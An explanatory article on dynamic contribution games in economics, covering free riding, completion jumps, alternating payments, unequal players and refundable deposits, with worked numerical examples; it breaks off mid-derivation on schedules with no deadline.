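# Dynamic contribution games and stepwise commitment to joint projects

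## What is a contribution game, and why can one round of giving fail?

A contribution game is an economic model in which several parties each choose how much to contribute to a project that benefits them all. Examples include farmers draining a common field, listeners donating to a public radio station, and governments cutting pollution that crosses their borders. Each party benefits whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to free ride, which means contributing less than its share and relying on the others. In the one-shot game, everyone contributes once, at the same time. In a dynamic contribution game, the parties contribute over several rounds and see the running total between rounds. Economists study when spreading contributions out completes a project that a single round could not, and when it only gives people more chances to wait.

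David Hume described this problem in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the whole project will collapse if he fails to do his part. He thought a thousand people could not manage it, because so large a plan is hard to coordinate and each of them "would lay the whole burden on others". *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the passage and lists three conditions that produce this temptation: what a member of the group gets depends mainly on what the others put in, a member's own payment probably costs that member more than it returns, and one member's choice has little effect on what the others give.

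Under those conditions a group can fail in two ways. Some people may contribute enough for the good to exist while the rest ride free, so the group gets less of it than it should. Or everyone may hold back, which is still a free rider problem even though no good is produced for anyone to ride free on. Contributions don't have to be money. The encyclopedia includes both gifts of one's own resources and restraint, such as limiting one's own pollution.

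### The one-shot game

The notation comes from Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews, whose model of 2000 is one of the founding works of the field. A project needs total contributions of X* to be finished; X* is the completion point. Write X for the total that the players actually give. Each player's benefit is then

- λX, if X is below X*;
- V, if X reaches or passes X*.

Each unit that anyone gives is worth λ to every player, including the giver, where λ is between 0 and 1. A giver who does not finish the project therefore loses 1 − λ on each unit. Money beyond X* adds no benefit. A player's payoff is the benefit minus the player's own payment, which is a sunk contribution because the player does not get it back if the project fails.

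Completing the project raises the benefit from just under λX* to V. This increase, b = V − λX*, is called the completion jump. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, give the example of donations for homeless people, which do some good at once but much more when there is enough money to build a shelter. The situation is a dilemma because we also assume that the project is worth its cost to the group of n players (nV > X*) but not to any one of them alone (V < X*).

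Take two players, A and B, with X* = 100, V = 60 for each of them, and λ = 0.5. A project just short of completion is worth almost 50 to each player, so b = 10. The completed project is worth 120 to them together and costs 100. The obvious plan is for each to give 50, which leaves each with 60 − 50 = 10.

If A expects B to give 50, A does better by giving nothing. The project then stops halfway, but half a project is worth 25 to A, which is more than the 10 A would gain by also giving 50. B has spent 50 on something worth 25 to B and so loses 25. B can foresee this and has the same temptation to give nothing, so the plan fails before anyone has paid.

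Game theorists describe the failure using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Giving 50 each is not an equilibrium, but both giving nothing is, because if A's partner gives nothing, A would have to pay the whole 100 to receive 60.

### How much a player will pay to finish

How large a bill would A accept? Suppose the others' payments leave a gap of r. A has only two sensible options, since a payment smaller than r loses 1 − λ on every unit and a payment larger than r wastes the excess. Closing the gap leaves A with V − r. Paying nothing leaves A with λ(X* − r), the value of what the others have paid for. A prefers to finish, or is at least indifferent, when

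V − r ≥ λ(X* − r).

Moving the terms in r to one side gives V − λX* ≥ (1 − λ)r. The left side is the completion jump, so the condition becomes

r ≤ b / (1 − λ) = c*.

This c* is the critical contribution, the most a player would willingly pay to finish the project at once. The formula has a plain reading. Each unit costs its giver 1 − λ after the giver's own share of the benefit, and the whole payment buys a jump of b. In the example c* = 10 / 0.5 = 20, and the switch shows up when B's payment varies:

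| B gives | Gap left for A | A's payoff from closing it | A's payoff from giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

The plan fails even if A and B split the 100 unevenly, because one of them would still have to pay at least 50 and neither will pay more than 20.

The argument extends to any number of players. In equilibrium, total payments cannot be strictly between 0 and X*, because anyone who had paid would do better to keep the money. They cannot exceed X* either, because someone could pay less and the project would still be finished. So if the players finish the project, their payments add up to exactly X*, and none of them pays more than their own critical contribution. Such a division exists if and only if the critical contributions add up to at least X*. For n identical players, the condition is n × b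 / (1 − λ) ≥ X*. Two players with c* = 20 would pay at most 40 between them, so they cannot fund a project that costs 100.

Duffy and colleagues used the same arithmetic to design a laboratory game. Each of three players has six chips. A chip is worth 10 cents to a player who keeps it, and 5 cents to every member if given to the group. Once the group has twelve chips, each member receives 70 cents, 10 cents more than the chips alone would bring. That jump equals the value of one kept chip, so c* is two chips. Three players would together give six chips, half of what the project needs. If all of them gave four chips, each would leave with 90 cents, but a player who gave none while the other two gave four each would leave with a dollar. In theory, then, nobody gives anything and everyone keeps 60 cents.

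### A coordination game or a prisoners' dilemma

The result of the one-shot game depends on how much of the benefit arrives only when the project is finished. In the next table, the project costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of the two players once finished. Only λ, the value of each unit given before completion, changes. If both players give 50, each ends up with 10 whatever λ is. The last column shows what a player would get by free riding instead.

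| λ | Jump b | c* for each player | Both together | Payoff from giving nothing when the other gives 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

With λ = 0 an unfinished project is worthless, like a ditch that stops short of the river. This case is close to Hume's two neighbours. Each player would pay up to 60, so an even split is an equilibrium, and so is a split of 40 and 60. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither player will pay the full 100 alone. Economists call this a coordination game. Each player is willing to pay if the other will, but doubt about the other can keep both from paying.

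At λ = 0.6 there is no jump. Each unit a player gives always leaves that player 0.4 worse off, so giving nothing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Both players end with 0, though each could have had 10. This is a prisoners' dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

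The running example, at λ = 0.5, has a jump, but it is too small. Giving nothing is not quite dominant there, because A would top up a gift of 90 from B. But B will never give more than 60, since any larger gift loses B money even if the project succeeds. A can therefore expect a gap of at least 40, twice what A is willing to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls a game like this, in which the selfish outcome is the only equilibrium without being dominant, an "equilibrium PD". Players who reason carefully do as badly in it as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

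Benefits that arrive before the project is finished are good in themselves. But the table shows that, if the value of the finished project is held fixed, these early benefits are what make free riding worthwhile, because the free rider receives them without contributing.

A large jump does not guarantee that one round will complete the project either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a vote in which 25 supporters of a proposal need 13 votes to win. If everyone knows how everyone else will act, then in equilibrium either nobody votes or exactly 13 supporters do. A supporter who cannot tell how many others will vote has less reason to go, since their vote may be useless if few others come and unnecessary if many do. When supporters know very little about each other, staying at home becomes the better choice for all of them. Completing a project in one round therefore requires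 both a large enough jump and fairly confident expectations about who will contribute what.

### Paying more than once

In a one-shot game, A's contribution cannot influence B's, because B sees it too late. Playing several rounds removes that obstacle but also lets everyone procrastinate. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, call time "both a curse and a blessing" in such problems because it tempts people to wait and see what others do, but also lets them coordinate and learn. Their examples include the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which took more than two years to collect ratifications from half the countries. The harm from waiting can outweigh the benefits. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, showed that partners who take turns paying may leave a worthwhile project unfinished.

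In games with several rounds, the discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a payoff one period away. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 60 that arrives next period counts as 54 today, and the same benefit two periods away counts as 48.6. A patient player has a δ near 1 and loses little by waiting for the project.

The other term is subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating at any point the game could reach, even points it never reaches when everyone follows those strategies. This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose A and B have already paid 85 of the 100. A may pay next, then B, and then the game ends. B announces that B will pay nothing, whatever A does. If A believes this, A's best reply is to pay the last 15, since finishing leaves A with 45 and stopping leaves 42.5. (These figures exclude earlier payments,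 which are sunk.) Neither player can then gain by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A pays nothing, B faces the same choice between 45 and 42.5, and pays. B's threat is therefore not credible, and in the subgame perfect equilibrium B pays the 15. The same test applies to any threat that might sustain a long series of contributions, such as a threat to stop paying if somebody else does.

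The idea that a series of small payments could succeed where one large payment fails is older than these models. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) proposed it in *An Essay on Bargaining*, while discussing promises that no court will enforce. He argued that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy trust whose future value exceeds the immediate gain. Parties who lack that trust can build it by settling minor matters first, for "practice". Schelling then considered parties who have no future dealings to protect. Suppose two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first, and because both foresee this, they may never agree. Schelling proposed dividing the gift into consecutive small contributions, so that "each can try the other's good faith for a small price". Neither then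 has to risk more than one instalment at a time, and the first payment becomes much less risky.

Schelling reprinted the essay in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, so economists usually date the suggestion to that year. The passage is on pages 45 and 46 of the later edition (Schelling, 1980). He had already recommended the same tactic for threats. Recipients may not believe a donor government that threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds, but the government can show it is serious by cutting aid a little for each small misuse. Charities had found their own version of the tactic. Duffy and colleagues cite the March of Dimes, which collected dimes for polio research in transparent canisters that let each giver see what others had given.

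Schelling's informal Red Cross example leaves a problem unsolved. If the million is split into ten instalments of $100,000, a party who withholds the tenth has no later instalment to lose, so two purely selfish parties both keep their money. Because both foresee this, neither has a reason to pay the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier instalment. A project with a completion jump can avoid this problem, because once the remaining gap is less than c*, a player gains by closing it even though nothing comes afterwards.

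## Why did Admati and Perry find that taking turns can stop a worthwhile project?

In the earlier example, a project costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of two players, or 120 in total, but only once it is finished. The players can complete it in a single round by giving 50 each. If they instead take turns, for as many turns as they like, under the rules of Admati and Perry's 1991 model, neither player ever pays anything and the project never begins.

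### The rules of the game

The two players, A and B, move in alternate periods. On each turn the mover may pay any amount, including nothing, and the other player sees the new total before moving. Payments are sunk, and neither player receives anything until the total reaches X*, when each receives V and the game ends. Both players discount by δ per period. They have no deadline and cannot commit to later payments.

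Admati and Perry also assume that the cost of contributing is strictly convex, so a large payment made all at once is a heavier burden than the same amount paid in parts. Ten hours of volunteer work in one day, for example, tire a person more than two hours on each of five days. Suppose the curvature is very slight, so that paying 10 costs barely more than 10. We can then ignore it except to break ties. A player who would otherwise be indifferent between a large payment now and a smaller one chooses the smaller.

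### Working back from the last payment

The game has no fixed last period, but if the players finish the project, somebody makes a last payment, and the reasoning can start there. Suppose that r is left to pay and it is A's turn. Paying r gives A V − r. The best A can hope for by waiting is that B finishes one period later, which is worth δV. So A is sure to finish when V − r ≥ δV, and the largest such r is

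R1 = (1 − δ)V.

With V = 60 and δ = 0.9, R1 is 6, because a player who doesn't pay still gets the project one period later, and the delay reduces its value by only 6. In the one-shot game, the same player would have paid up to 60, because not paying meant losing the project.

Now suppose that slightly more is left, 6 + x. A could pay all of it, or pay x and leave the last 6 to B. Leaving the 6 saves A 6 and delays the benefit by one period, which also costs 6, so A would be indifferent if costs were exactly linear. Convexity breaks the tie, and A pays only x. That gives A δV − x. If A pays nothing, B is in the position that A was in and pays x, and A pays the last 6 two periods from now. Waiting is therefore worth δ²(V − R1), which equals δ³V because V − R1 = δV. A pays x only if

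δV − x ≥ δ³V,

so the largest payment before the last one is R2 = δV(1 − δ²), or 10.3.

One step further back, paying x is worth δ³V − x to A and waiting is worth δ⁵V. The limit is R3 = δ³V(1 − δ²), which is δ² times R2. The pattern then repeats, because each player moves only every second period:

R(k+1) = δ²R(k), for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

The table gives the steps for V = 60 and δ = 0.9, counting back from the end.

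| Payments still to come | Largest size of the first of them | Highest cost that they can cover together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 51.9 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 59.0 |

Together, k payments can cover at most V(1 − δ^(2k−1)). As k grows, this total approaches V, which is 60 here, but never reaches it. A project that costs 60 or more therefore never starts, although the pair would gain from any project that costs less than 120. One player alone would have bought any project that costs less than 60, so adding a second player who wants the project just as much does not let the pair finish a larger one.

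Taking turns also reduces the gain from projects that the players do finish. In one example, A and B complete a project that costs 40 in six payments of about 3.2, 5.5, 6.7, 8.3, 10.3 and 6, and the benefit arrives five periods after the first payment. Measured from the start, A gains 20.0 and B gains 20.9. If A had paid the whole 40 on the first turn, A would also have gained 20, and B would have gained 60. Paying in small steps therefore loses about half of the pair's possible gain.

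Quicker turns don't solve this problem. Setting δ = 0.99 is like having the players move about ten times as often, and the same project then takes 56 payments. The benefit still loses more than 40 percent of its value while the players wait for it, and the most they can cover is still 60.

### Why nobody pays more than the minimum

If A pays 1 more than the planned step, B will pay 1 less, because B pays just enough to bring the gap down to the next threshold. The project still finishes on the same date, so A's extra payment only saves B money.

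A player therefore pays only what it takes to move the project one stage forward, and only if the gain still to come is worth that price. When r is left to pay, the player whose turn it is can expect a gain of V − r, the same as if that player paid all of r alone. That is why A gains 20 on the project that costs 40. With 60 left to pay, the expected gain is zero. Somebody would have to pay 40 to bring the gap down from 100 to 60, but neither player will, because there would be nothing left to gain.

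Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar (2022) point out in *Collaboration Between and Within Groups* that a player can't credibly plan to pay heavily early and then ease off. Once the project is nearly finished, the early payer will want to finish it, and the partner can count on that. A generous first payment could work if the payer could then refuse to give any more. Without that ability, each player holds money back to stop the other from taking advantage.

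The same paper contrasts these all-or-nothing projects with goods that bring benefits continuously. When benefits are continuous, a contribution today reduces what others give later, because they already have some of the good. In an all-or-nothing project, a contribution brings completion closer and makes the next player willing to give more. Payments in the example grow from 3.2 to 10.3 before a small final one. At the beginning, however, completion is so far away that this encouragement is worth almost nothing.

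### Which rule does the damage?

Marx and Matthews attributed the result mainly to players being forced to take turns. When they changed any one of three features of the game, they found equilibria in which players complete larger projects. The limits for the running example are as follows.

| Rules | Highest cost the two players can cover |
|---|---|
| Turns, no deadline, slightly convex costs | just under 60 |
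| Turns, no deadline, exactly linear costs | 114 |
| Turns, with a known last period | 114 |
| Both may pay in every period | 120 |

With exactly linear costs, a player facing a gap of 60 is still indifferent between finishing the project and leaving the last 6 to the other player. Suppose B always finishes when the gap is 60 or less. A then has no reason to pay when the gap is between 6 and 60, but has a good reason to pay when it is 100. By paying 40, A gets B to pay the remaining 60 one period later, which leaves A with 54 − 40 = 14 and B with no net gain. The condition is X* ≤ (1 + δ)V, since A must be willing to pay everything above V for a benefit worth δV. Samejima (2020) restates this equilibrium in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*. It requires B to finish despite gaining nothing, and the equilibrium with small steps still exists, so exactly linear costs make the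 good outcome possible but don't guarantee it.

With a deadline, the player with the last turn cannot leave anything to the other, and so will pay up to 60 instead of up to 6. The player who moves just before knows this, so pays the first 40. The limit is again (1 + δ)V, and it holds even when costs are slightly convex, provided each player has at least one turn. If the deadline is far off, though, the players may do nothing until the last two turns.

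When both players can pay in the same period, each can give 50 at once. If one gives less and the other leaves that player to make up the whole shortfall, giving less only delays the project. This works for any cost up to 2V, provided neither player's share exceeds V. It requires neither a deadline nor exactly linear costs, which is the best evidence that taking turns causes the failure. When players take turns, no single period can raise more than one player is willing to pay.

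But taking turns does not harm every kind of project. Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, studied projects whose benefit rises smoothly with every contribution, and in which each player would always prefer, in a single round, to give nothing more. He proved that as the players become very patient, who moves when no longer affects which outcomes they can come close to in equilibrium. Taking turns can do harm when the benefit arrives all at once or, as in one of Matthews's examples, when it is continuous but climbs so steeply near completion that it has the same effect.

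Another way to change the game is to let each player pay only once. Tajika (2019), in *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game*, analysed this rule in a game with a fixed number of periods. If there are at least as many periods as players, every equilibrium is efficient and the players complete the project in the first period. When players can pay repeatedly, such games can also have inefficient equilibria. Tajika's rule prevents the piecemeal giving that causes delay in Admati and Perry's game. Admati and Perry themselves avoided the inefficiency with a "subscription game", in which players pay what they pledged only once the pledges cover the full cost.

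### Players who want the project unequally

Identical players simplify the mathematics, but real partners seldom want a project exactly equally. In *Voluntary Contributions to a Joint Project with Asymmetric Agents* (2003), Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel kept the alternating turns and sunk payments, made costs exactly linear, and let one player value the project more than the other. In equilibrium, each player makes at most one large payment instead of a series of small ones.

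Suppose A values the project at 59 and B at 61, with δ = 0.9 as before. A loses 5.9 from a period's delay and B loses 6.1, so each is sure to close a final gap up to that size. If B leaves the last 5.9 to A, B saves 5.9 but loses 6.1 through the delay, so B would rather finish. A would rather leave the last 6.1 to B, because this saves A 6.1 and the delay loses A only 5.9. A therefore waits for B to finish, and B, who expects this, only loses by holding back. The same reasoning extends to every gap that B can close without a loss, up to 61.

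Samejima sets out the full equilibrium. Here, the two values are V_low and V_high, and the project costs more than either but less than their sum.

- The keener player finishes the project whenever the remaining gap is V_high or less, and otherwise pays nothing.
- The less keen player pays the gap down to V_high, provided it is no larger than δV_low + V_high. Once the gap is V_high or less, this player waits, unless so little is left, (1 − δ)V_low or less, that finishing at once is better.

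For a project that costs 100, A pays 39 and B then pays 61. A gains 0.9 × 59 − 39 = 14.1, and B gains nothing. If B has the first turn, B passes, and the same two payments follow one period later. The player with the lower value takes the entire gain, so B is worse off for valuing the project slightly more. Iaryczower and colleagues attribute this to a failure of commitment, because the player who values the project more cannot credibly refuse to finish once the remaining cost is below that value.

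Matthews's analysis shows why the players cannot simply agree on 50 each. Suppose they try, and A stops at 49. B can pay 51 immediately, or wait two periods for A to add the missing unit and for B's turn to come round. B expects a gain of 11 from the even split, and a two-period delay would reduce that gain by 19 percent, or about 2.1, so B will cover any shortfall smaller than 2.1. A can exploit this by giving only 48, and the same argument applies to each new split until B has no gain left. With no discounting (δ = 1), B loses nothing by waiting, so the argument fails. Matthews shows that the players can then sustain any division of the cost in which neither pays more than the project is worth to them, whereas with even slight discounting only one of these possibilities remains.

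Samejima tested the role of commitment by letting a player promise, before the turns begin, to pay a fixed amount if that payment would finish the project. Suppose only B can make such a promise, and B promises 41, leaving 59 to be paid. B now stands to gain only 20 from completion, while A stands to gain 59, so A is now the more eager player. A pays the 59 on the first turn, B pays the promised 41, and B gets the entire gain of 20. When both players can make promises, both end with a positive gain. B was therefore weak in the original game because it could not limit a future payment, not because of its higher value itself.

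The remaining inefficiency is fairly small. The project fails only if it costs more than δV_low + V_high, which is 114.1 in the example, while the two players together value it at 120. The gap shrinks as the players become more patient, and at δ = 0.99 the limit is 119.4. Admati and Perry's identical players, by contrast, can't complete a project that costs more than 60 at any discount factor below 1.

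Compte and Jehiel concluded, in a passage quoted by Iaryczower and colleagues, that sunk payments do "not per se provide a satisfactory explanation" of why partners alternate in small steps. The calculation supports them, but it depends on costs being exactly linear. B is only 0.2 better off finishing the project than leaving the last 5.9 to A. If making one large payment instead of a slightly smaller one costs B more than 0.2 extra, B will leave the 5.9 to A. When costs are a little convex and the players a little unequal, the outcome depends on whether the convexity or the inequality has the stronger effect. Matthews notes that convex costs are also a reason to pay in instalments even without free riding, since a person working alone would spread the effort too.

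Compte and Jehiel (2004) offered a different explanation for small steps in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*. In their model, either party can walk away at any time, and each concession improves what the other party would get by walking away. Leaving wastes some of the possible gain, so both would rather agree. But a large concession makes leaving more attractive to the other party, so each has a reason to concede slowly.

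### Several people on each side

Contributions also come in small steps, even with linear costs, when each side has more than one member. Iaryczower and colleagues modelled a team of two groups that value the finished project differently, such as junior and senior researchers working on a paper in a laboratory. In each period, one randomly chosen person may contribute. If each group has a single member, two large contributions complete the project, as in Compte and Jehiel's game. With more members, the person chosen can leave part of the work to a colleague who wants the project equally.

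If the juniors are the keener group, any junior who gets a turn when the project is nearly complete will finish it. The seniors only move it forward in steps, which get smaller the further the project is from completion, and beyond some distance they contribute nothing. Large projects therefore break up into stages, and in each stage members of one group do the work while the other group does nothing. The groups alternate in cycles that nobody imposed.

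Delay grows faster than the size of the project, and the team never finishes some worthwhile projects however patient its members are. This is closer to Admati and Perry's pessimistic result than to the case of two unequal individuals, where the losses are modest. Mancur Olson suggested in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups whose members have very unequal interests would provide shared goods somewhat less badly, and differences between people also help in this model. A team of two equally large groups can complete bigger projects than a team of identical people, even when the two groups value the project almost equally. If the project is large enough, the mixed team also finishes sooner on average.

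## How can small contributions complete a project that one round cannot?

In the one-shot example, where λ is 0.5 and finishing adds a jump of 10, neither A nor B will pay more than 20 at once, so one round cannot fund a project that costs 100. Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, showed that several rounds can complete such a project, even if the players care only about their own payoffs. If A and B each pay 10 in the first round and 20 in each of the next two, they complete the project and each gain 10.

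Both players may pay in every round, unlike in Admati and Perry's game. They choose at the same time and can give any amount, including nothing. After each round they see the new total but not who gave what. Payments are sunk, as before. If the players discount the future, a unit paid today is worth λ to each of them today, and the jump counts from the round in which they finish the project.

The players follow a schedule of payments for as long as the total matches it. If the total ever falls short, everyone stops contributing for good. This is a grim punishment, and it works without anyone knowing who paid too little, because it falls on the whole group. Matthews points out that never contributing again is the harshest thing that players can do to one another in a game where every contribution helps everybody else. So if this threat cannot hold a schedule together, no other threat can.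 (Whether the players would really carry it out is a separate question.)

### Why a small step is harder to skip

In the one-round plan, A is 15 better off keeping the 50. B pays in full at the same time, so A's refusal cannot reduce B's payment.

Suppose A skips the first payment of 10 in the three-round plan. A saves 10 but loses the 5 that payment would have brought, for a gain of only 5. B has paid just 10 so far and will now never pay the other 40, which would have been worth 20 to A. Splitting the payment makes skipping less profitable because A has less to save in any one round and more of B's money still depends on what A does.

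Marx and Matthews's condition for a schedule to survive compares these two amounts. In every round and for every player,

(1 − λ) × today's contribution ≤ the discounted value of what follows.

The left side is what a player saves by skipping, after subtracting that player's own share of the benefit. The right side is what the player loses when everyone stops. It consists of

- λ times everything the others would have paid in later rounds,
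- minus (1 − λ) times the player's own later payments,
- plus the jump b.

Each item is multiplied by δ once for every round of delay. In the last round, only the jump is left and there is no delay, so the condition becomes the familiar limit c* = b / (1 − λ).

We only need to check whether a player gains by contributing nothing, because contributing part of the planned amount triggers the same collapse and the player loses 1 − λ on every unit contributed.

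A player could also depart from the schedule by paying more than planned, to finish early and get the jump sooner. Without discounting, this is never attractive, because the player only takes on the other's remaining share. With discounting, it can be. Suppose δ = 0.9 and each player has only 1 left to pay in the last round. Waiting for that round is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to A. If A pays both remaining units today, A spends 2, gets 1 back in benefits and receives the jump of 10 at once, which is also worth 9. With any smaller last step, A would rather finish now. A schedule must therefore also ensure that no player gains by paying off the remaining gap early. This is easy if the last payments are large. When each player has 20 left to pay, finishing alone would cost A 20, net of A's share of the benefits, for a jump worth 10.

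### Building the schedule backwards

We write c(0) for the largest payment a player will make in the last round, c(1) for the largest in the round before it, and so on. We already know that c(0) = c*, which is 20 in the example.

In the round before the last, A looks ahead to one more exchange of payments. A will pay c* in it and receive the jump, and these cancel out, because c* is by definition the payment whose net cost equals the jump. All that is left for A to look forward to is A's benefit from what the others will pay. This arrives one round later, so

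(1 − λ) × c(1) = δ × λ × the others' c(0).

The same cancellation happens one round earlier, since A's payment c(1) costs exactly as much as the value of what comes after it. The rule for every earlier round is therefore

c(k) = δ × [λ / (1 − λ)] × the others' c(k − 1).

In the running example, λ / (1 − λ) is 1 and there is one other player. If we also set δ = 1, each player can contribute up to 20 per round. The project costs 100. Two rounds can raise at most 80 and three can raise 120, so with three rounds each player can lower the first payment to 10.

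| Round | Each player pays | Total so far | A's final payoff if A skips this round | A's final payoff if nobody skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

To check the last row, suppose A skips round 3. By then A has paid 30 and B has paid 50. The total of 80 is worth 40 to A, so A's net gain is 40 − 30 = 10.

A never gains by skipping a round, but A doesn't lose by skipping round 2 or 3 either. Players who want a safety margin can spread their payments over more rounds. If they pay 10 each in five rounds, A ends with 10 by paying every time and with 5 by skipping any one round.

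Duffy and colleagues built a margin of this kind into their laboratory game with chips. In the four-round game, each player leaves with 90 cents if everyone gives one chip per round. A player who stops in round 1 leaves with 70 cents, and one who stops in round 2, 3 or 4 leaves with 75, 80 or 85. Stopping later pays more because the player benefits from more of the others' chips, but it always pays less than giving in every round.

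The steps don't have to be equal or increasing. In the chip game, two rounds are enough. Each player can give two chips in each round, or three and then one. The first contribution can be larger because each player has two partners, and skipping early forfeits both partners' later chips. The rule above therefore gives a limit of four chips in the first of two rounds and two in the last. Both plans, though, have a round in which a player would do just as well by stopping.

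### How many rounds, and how much patience?

Impatient players value later payments less, so the early steps must be smaller. With δ = 0.9, the limits for the last three rounds of the running example are 16.2, 18 and 20. A and B can pay 12, 18 and 20. Each gains 8.1 instead of 10 because the jump arrives two rounds after they start.

If the players are too impatient, extra rounds are not enough to complete the project. At δ = 0.5, the limits for each player are 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 40, so the pair can raise at most 80 however many rounds they have. To complete the project in this example, they need a δ above 0.6.

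The number of rounds also depends on how much of the benefit arrives early. In the next table, the cost is still 100 and the finished project is still worth 60 to each player, δ is set to 1, and only λ varies.

| λ | Jump b | c* | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 33.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 11.1 | 4 |
| 0.59 | 1 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

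Early benefits make the one-shot dilemma worse, but over several rounds they also help sustain contributions, because the more each unit is worth to A, the more A loses when B stops contributing. At λ = 0.59, a player will contribute at most 2.4 in the last round, but this limit rises by 44 percent with each step back from the end, reaching about 15 in the second of the seven rounds.

When δ = 1, the rule for c(k) implies that with any jump, however small, enough rounds will finish any project that is worth more to the group than it costs. If a unit is worth at least as much to the whole group as it costs (nλ is 1 or more), the limits never shrink as we work back from the end, so enough of them will add up to any total. If nλ is below 1, the limits do shrink, but the total they can raise approaches nb / (1 − nλ). This exceeds X* exactly when nV does, that is, when the project is worth more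 to the group than it costs.

This assumes that players can divide their payments as finely as they like. With whole chips, the jump has a minimum size, because each chip leaves its giver 5 cents worse off and nobody will give the last one unless finishing adds at least that much. Duffy and colleagues chose a jump of 10 cents for this reason. Players could not have finished the project even in four rounds if the jump were below 5 cents, and could have finished it in a single round if it were above 20 cents.

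### Without a jump, a known last round undoes the whole plan

The bottom row of the table is the prisoners' dilemma, in which finishing the project brings no extra benefit. Suppose there are a hundred rounds. In round 100, a player loses 0.4 on every unit given, even after counting the benefit, and giving can't secure any later contributions, so nobody gives. The same reasoning then rules out giving in round 99 and in every round before it, just as it rules out Schelling's instalments to the Red Cross when both donors are purely selfish. In the formula, c* is 0, so every earlier step, being a multiple of it, is also 0.

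On a project that costs 100, a jump of 1 lets the players finish in seven rounds, whereas with no jump they would raise nothing even in a thousand rounds.

Duffy and colleagues note that Compte and Jehiel's 2004 game, in which either party can walk away, has the same feature. Contributions build up gradually if completing the project brings a jump in payoff. Without that jump, no player will agree to make the last contribution, so in equilibrium nobody starts contributing.

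The jump matters because it gives the players something to lose in the last round, and they may be able to create such a stake themselves. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, studied games that repeat a fixed number of times, such as a prisoners' dilemma or a public goods game, where the same unraveling destroys cooperation. In each period, after seeing what everyone did, a player may leave a deposit with a neutral intermediary. At the end, the intermediary returns the deposits to everyone except the first player who broke the plan. Refusing to leave a deposit also counts as breaking the plan.

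Here is how deposits could work for A and B at λ = 0.6 with only two rounds and no discounting.

1. Each pays 15 into the project.
2. Each leaves a deposit of 15.
3. Each pays another 35 into the project and gets the deposit back.

In the last round, a player who withholds the 35 loses 0.6 × 35 = 21 in benefit, so the net saving is 14, which is less than the deposit of 15 the player forfeits. A player who refuses to leave a deposit gives up the second round, which is worth 0.6 × 70 − 35 = 7. If A skips the first payment, A gets 0.6 × 15 = 9, compared with 10 from the full plan. A therefore cooperates at every stage, and two rounds complete a project that no number of rounds could finish without deposits.

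When people discount the future, the present value of their deposits can also be much smaller than the stake they build up. At δ = 0.9, leaving 1 in every round has a present value of at most 10, no matter how long the game lasts, yet after a hundred rounds the stake is 100. Salizzoni and colleagues used this difference to prove that, in a long enough finite game, deposits can support any pattern of play that players would have a strict incentive to follow in an endless game under the threat of permanent non-cooperation. The players need the stake only towards the end, so collecting it late reduces the present value of the deposits. For the prisoners' dilemma, two or three periods can be enough.

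The scheme does require an intermediary that sees who did what, follows the refund rule and stays solvent. The players in Marx and Matthews's model need no intermediary and only have to see the total contributed. In practice, a group that already has somebody it trusts to do all this has solved a large part of its problem.

A deadline does no harm when most of the reward comes at the end. Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, describe a team whose members work continuously on a project and receive a lump sum only when they finish it. Their strategies are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the project's current state and, if there is a deadline, the time, so members don't punish each other for past laziness. They still make progress, and they work harder as the end approaches, because the cost of effort is immediate while the reward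 is delayed. A deadline later than the date on which the team would have finished anyway changes nothing. With an earlier deadline, the members work faster and finish exactly on time, unless that would leave them worse off than never starting. The plan doesn't unravel from the last step backward, because the last bit of work earns the whole reward.

### Without a deadline, the payments never end

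Unraveling starts from a last round. If A and B can go on paying forever, there is no last round, so each can pay now to keep later payments coming, and contributions become possible even without a jump.

The players cannot finish the project in any round, though. If they did, the payments in that round would be the last, and each player would do better to keep the money. So the total must keep getting closer to 100 without reaching it.

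We can find the fastest schedule by making each payment as large as the underpayment condition allows. As before, a player's next payment cancels against the value of everything after it, which leaves

(1 − λ) × this round's payment = δ × λ × (n − 1) × next round's payment.

Each payment is therefore a fixed fraction of the one before:

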